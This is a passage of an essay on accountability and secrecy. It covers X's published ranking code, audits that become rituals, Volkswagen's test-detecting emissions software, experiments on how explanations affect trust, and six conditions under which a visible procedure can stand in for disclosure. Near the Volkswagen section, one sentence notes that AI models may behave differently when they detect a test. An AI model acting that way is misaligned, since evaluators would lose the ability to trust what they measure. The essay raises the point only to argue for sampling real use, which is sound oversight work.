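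The code was also out of date. In 2023 Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but X has made only two substantial updates to the public copy since first releasing it. In January 2026 X separately published a rewritten version. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine it, partly because X's help pages still referred to the old one.

The 2025 version of X's code contains leftovers from 2023, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying accounts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts had disappeared or were in code that never ran. A careless reader could therefore have accused X of still boosting paying accounts this way when it had apparently stopped.

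All this supports Kroll and colleagues on both points, but X never disclosed everything. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that X should publish more, including the real weights, a list of the code in use, and updates whenever the live system changes. Their audit is good evidence that publishing code alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence against disclosure in general.

Publication also revealed that X was boosting paying accounts in 2023, which a proof of consistent treatment could not have done. If X had kept its code secret and published a cryptographic proof that it ranked every post by the same rule, the proof would have been valid even though the rule included the boost.

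The code also gave outsiders more precise questions to ask. Grok can label a post's political leaning, and according to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment. But the program can also log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user saw, and they could not tell whether X has turned this logging on or what it does with the numbers. Approved researchers, who can request unpublished data about such risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, now know what to request.

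### Why people accept a fixed method

People may doubt auditors for the same reasons they doubt the systems being audited, because audit findings depend on human judgement. Raji and colleagues argue that auditors can overcome these doubts by visibly following an established method, as surveys on tax audits suggest. They connect this to procedural justice, the idea that people regard a result as legitimate because the process behind it was fair and thorough. In finance, companies also dismissed findings when they suspected that the auditors were dishonest or secretive about their methods.

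One argument for publishing an audit's method, even when the findings must stay confidential, is that a fixed method makes it harder for an auditor to be strict with one company and lenient with its competitor. A company can also check whether the auditor followed the method. But a company may accept a fixed method because it knows how to pass. Its acceptance helps get problems fixed but is weak evidence that the auditors found them all.

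The media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether looking inside a system is the right goal. *Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight Institute essay on governments' use of AI, quotes their view that "transparency alone cannot create accountable systems". They recommend looking across a system, at the people and organisations around it, as Cobbe and colleagues do with their records of commissioning and use. Complete access to the triage model's weights wouldn't show that nurses accept its rankings within two seconds, or who could order the hospital to stop using it.

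Cobbe and colleagues add that publishing technical details can shift the work of finding errors onto the people affected. Few patients want to study a model, and most can't choose a different one. But this criticism also applies to cryptographic proofs, because a patient who learns that the hospital applied a sealed rule correctly knows even less about the nurses than one who has read the code.

### When the procedure is sound and the result is wrong

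In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished between procedures that make a result fair and procedures that aim at a correct result but can miss it. A lottery has no separate standard for who ought to win, so a fair draw makes the result fair. A criminal trial has a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, and even a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person. The visa lottery resembles the first kind of procedure, while the triage model resembles the trial, because some patients are critically ill regardless of how the model ranks them.

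In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described a computer system that Colorado used to decide who could receive welfare benefits. Between 2004 and 2007, the state's programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, including one that denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to state law. The computer could apply such a rule to every applicant in the same way, so a proof of procedural regularity would not have exposed the error, and someone had to compare the rules with the law to find it.

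Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and intend their methods to work alongside transparency and auditing. They also expect officials who must fix a rule in advance to think harder about its effects. That is plausible, but in Colorado the programmers had already written the rules down, and the rules were still unlawful.

Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) that secrecy lets financial and internet companies make important decisions about people without having to defend them. He and Citron want credit scores to be much more open. But Pasquale has also proposed "qualified transparency", in which selected outsiders inspect a secret system on the public's behalf. In practice this is close to letting a judge open the tax authority's sealed rule. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the authority must justify secrecy or the public must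 justify disclosure.

The Knight Institute's essay criticises Kroll and colleagues more sharply, because their approach can reassure each person that officials followed the rules but gives the public no say in what the rules should be. Maria, the business owner whom the tax authority picked for an audit, may care less about equal treatment than about whether high travel expenses should make anyone a suspect. A parliament could debate which facts the authority may consider even if the exact limits stayed secret, so secrecy and public participation are partly compatible. But somebody still has to arrange that debate, even when a cryptographic proof shows that officials followed the rules.

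Private suppliers make disclosure harder because the public-records law often does not cover the information they hold. The essay cites a study of 157 uses of AI by American federal agencies, nearly half of which came from commercial suppliers or partnerships with them. The essay therefore recommends that agencies require suppliers by contract to share data.

### Audits that check only paperwork

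Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can turn into rituals. Auditors can rarely check all of an organisation's work, so they check its system of controls instead. The organisation responds with tidy evidence of controls, the auditors approve it, and everyone feels safer whether or not the work has improved. The Boeing inspector who checked the signatures on a repair without looking at the aeroplane was taking part in such a ritual.

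Power's criticism weakens the case for full disclosure at least as much as the case for confidential audits, because publishing all of Boeing's signatures would not have replaced the missing bolts. A better remedy is to have auditors examine the work itself, in places they choose. Raji and colleagues suggest a smaller improvement, which is for checklists to ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, because asking whether they considered it invites a quick "yes". Engineers can still copy last year's answer, but an auditor can notice that they did.

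Volkswagen exploited a procedure that examined the product itself. American regulators measured the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a published driving pattern. From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road the software switched off much of the exhaust treatment. The laboratories followed the official procedure, and their measurements were genuine.

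In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken on ordinary roads with equipment carried in the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models.

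Volkswagen could have published its laboratory results without being exposed. Publishing the engine software might have exposed it, but the computer scientists who later found the hidden function there already knew what to look for. The European Union responded by improving the test procedure. Since 2017 it has required road tests for new types of car, so manufacturers can no longer rely on a car detecting that it is in a laboratory. AI developers face a similar problem with models that behave differently when they detect a test, and could similarly sample a model's behaviour in real use.

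Measuring real results can also reveal unfairness that neither a published procedure nor published code would show. Kroll and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who sent people to negotiate for new cars using the same bargaining strategy. Dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men. Everybody knew how bargaining worked, so more openness about the procedure would not have revealed the disparity, and Ayres had to compare the prices to find it.

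### How people respond to explanations

Officials often promise openness to win trust, and several experiments have tested whether this works. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec compared three levels of openness among 103 people on an online course who had marked each other's essays. A statistical program adjusted the marks, because some people mark more harshly than others. The learners had also marked their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if their own mark was more than two points above the final one.

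He assigned the learners at random to one of three messages. Thirty-nine saw only their final mark. Another 34 also read a short explanation of how the program corrected for harsh and lenient markers. The last 30 saw the explanation, the individual marks from their peers and the adjustments. All of them then answered questions about how well they understood the marking, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a score for trust between 0 and 6:

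| What learners saw | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| The mark | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The mark and an explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The mark, the explanation and all the figures | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their mark, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did, by about one standard deviation. The explanation closed this gap, and the additional figures reopened it. The gap closed partly because the other learners trusted the system less, though that drop may be chance because the groups were so small. Kizilcec found no effect of openness on trust among learners who got roughly the mark they expected.

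He suggests that the figures confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. But some learners may have had a good reason to object, if the figures showed them that the program had lowered the marks their peers gave them, which the explanation left out. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measured trust, not whether the marks were right.

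*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) presented people with two invented decisions by public authorities, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The study varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the authority explained the decision. Explanation had a larger effect on trust than access did, and some of this trust extended to the official who made the decision, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and again found that explanations increased trust, but in their results access also mattered. FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies therefore classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

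The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has run similar experiments on political decisions. One with 1,032 participants, described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), used two invented decisions: closing a library to fund a non-profit organisation, and paying for pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. When the whole process was open, people tended to accept the library decision even if they disagreed with it. They were more willing to protest against the road safety decision, where politicians openly weighed lives against money. People were less likely to protest against that decision if the politicians had only given their reasons afterwards.

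Experiments on school decisions, reported in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, also support giving reasons. People were more willing to accept a decision made behind closed doors if the decision-makers carefully explained it afterwards. Opening the whole discussion won more acceptance than this only when the discussion was respectful and rational. After five experiments of this kind, de Fine Licht concluded in *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* that giving reasons can win at least as much acceptance as more demanding forms of openness.

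### Trust and deserved trust

These results measure whether people trust an authority, not whether it deserves trust, so they are weaker support for showing people the procedure and keeping the details private than they appear. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht reports another experiment, with 1,099 participants, in which people judged a decision fairer when they believed the process had been open. That belief depended largely on cues, such as an outsider's statement about how open the process was, and less on how open it had been. Actual openness had no direct effect on whether people accepted the decision.

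Explanations can work in the same superficial way. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 participants. Every kind of explanation they tried increased trust. They suggest people may be responding to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. This effect could help a dishonest police force as much as an honest one.

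An explanation is a reason for trust only if a dishonest authority would have had difficulty giving it. Suppose that 90 per cent of tax authorities apply their rule consistently. If every authority can publish a reassuring explanation, one that does so is still only 90 per cent likely to be consistent. Now suppose that every consistent authority can produce a valid cryptographic proof, but only one in a hundred inconsistent ones can. The chance that an authority with a valid proof is consistent is then

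0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01)

or about 99.9 per cent. The explanation might still win more trust than the proof, because most people find it easier to understand.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, warn that explanations can also shift blame. If a bank's program tells a rejected borrower that a higher income would have changed the result, the borrower may seem to control the outcome and so be responsible for it, even if they cannot earn more, while nobody asks the developers why they built the program that way. Lima and colleagues base this mainly on argument and earlier studies of blame, so it is uncertain how often this happens.

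Authorities should explain their procedures in plain language, because people are entitled to understand what happened to them, and should separately give experts something they can check. Kizilcec's results don't justify withholding the figures from a learner who asks for them.

### Six conditions

A visible procedure can reasonably take the place of full disclosure if it meets six conditions, each of which would prevent one of the failures above:

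1. **The claim is itself about procedure.** "We used one rule for everyone" qualifies, while "the rule is fair" does not. A claim about a result can also qualify if the procedure has a known chance of error, as with the hand checks of sampled ballots in an election.
2. **The authority fixed the rule first.** Otherwise it could choose a rule that produces the result it wants.
3. **Secrecy has a stated reason.** The reason has to fit the particular item. Fear of tax cheats justifies hiding the limit on travel expenses, but not the number of people the authority audits.
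4. **An independent party can see the content.** Somebody has to notice an unlawful rule like Colorado's or a test that the product can recognise.
5. **The authority has committed to the content and can open it later.** A judge can then be sure of reading the original document.
6. **People who suffer harm can force disclosure,** at least to a court. Without this, the authority decides whether anyone ever opens the envelope.

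The table applies these conditions to five claims. It uses the versions of the lottery and the tax rule that have commitments and proofs, and the precise version of the triage claim, in which the hospital's server logged every attempt.

| Condition | Visa lottery: "Nobody rigged the draw" | Tax audits: "We used one rule for everyone" | Triage model: "Version 3.2 passed the announced test" | X: "The political label doesn't affect ranking" | AI developer: "Our system is safe" |
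|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule fixed first | Yes | Yes, in January | Yes, on 10 January | No, X can change it at any time | Partly, since developers can revise their own frameworks |
| Reason for secrecy | Applicants could face reprisals | Tax cheats would exploit the rule | Patients' privacy | Perhaps trade secrets, but outsiders can't judge | Often good, since details could help attackers |
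| Independent party sees the content | Only if someone checks that the applicants are real | A judge, if someone sues | The hospital | EU regulators can demand an explanation | Mostly reviewers whom the company invites |
| Commitment that can be opened | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the hospital keeps the log's hash | No | Rarely |
| Harmed people can force disclosure | Through a court | Yes, if Maria can sue | Through a court, under the older liability rules | Uncertain | Usually only after the harm, if at all |
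| **Is the procedure enough?** | Yes, after a check of the applicants | Yes for equal treatment, no for whether the rule is sensible | Yes for the test result, no for safety on the ward | No | No |

The claim about X is the easiest of the failures to fix. X could file a hash of its live code and settings whenever it changes them, and let an independent auditor compare the live code and settings with the published version. X could do this without publishing its ranking weights. The auditor would also have to trace how the label is used in the services X has not released, because the published code already appears to support the claim.

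The tax authority satisfies most of the conditions, but its position depends heavily on Maria's right to sue. If suing costs more than the audit, few people will sue, and a mistake could remain in the sealed rule for years. A standing inspector who reads the rule every January would protect taxpayers better than a right that hardly anyone uses.

No commitment or fixed test can turn "our system is safe" into a claim about procedure, but a developer can separate out the procedural parts, such as which tests it ran, on which version, and who approved the release. A visible procedure could be enough to verify those parts. To verify the rest, independent reviewers need the test results, the failures and samples of how the system behaves in real use, and they need to be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.
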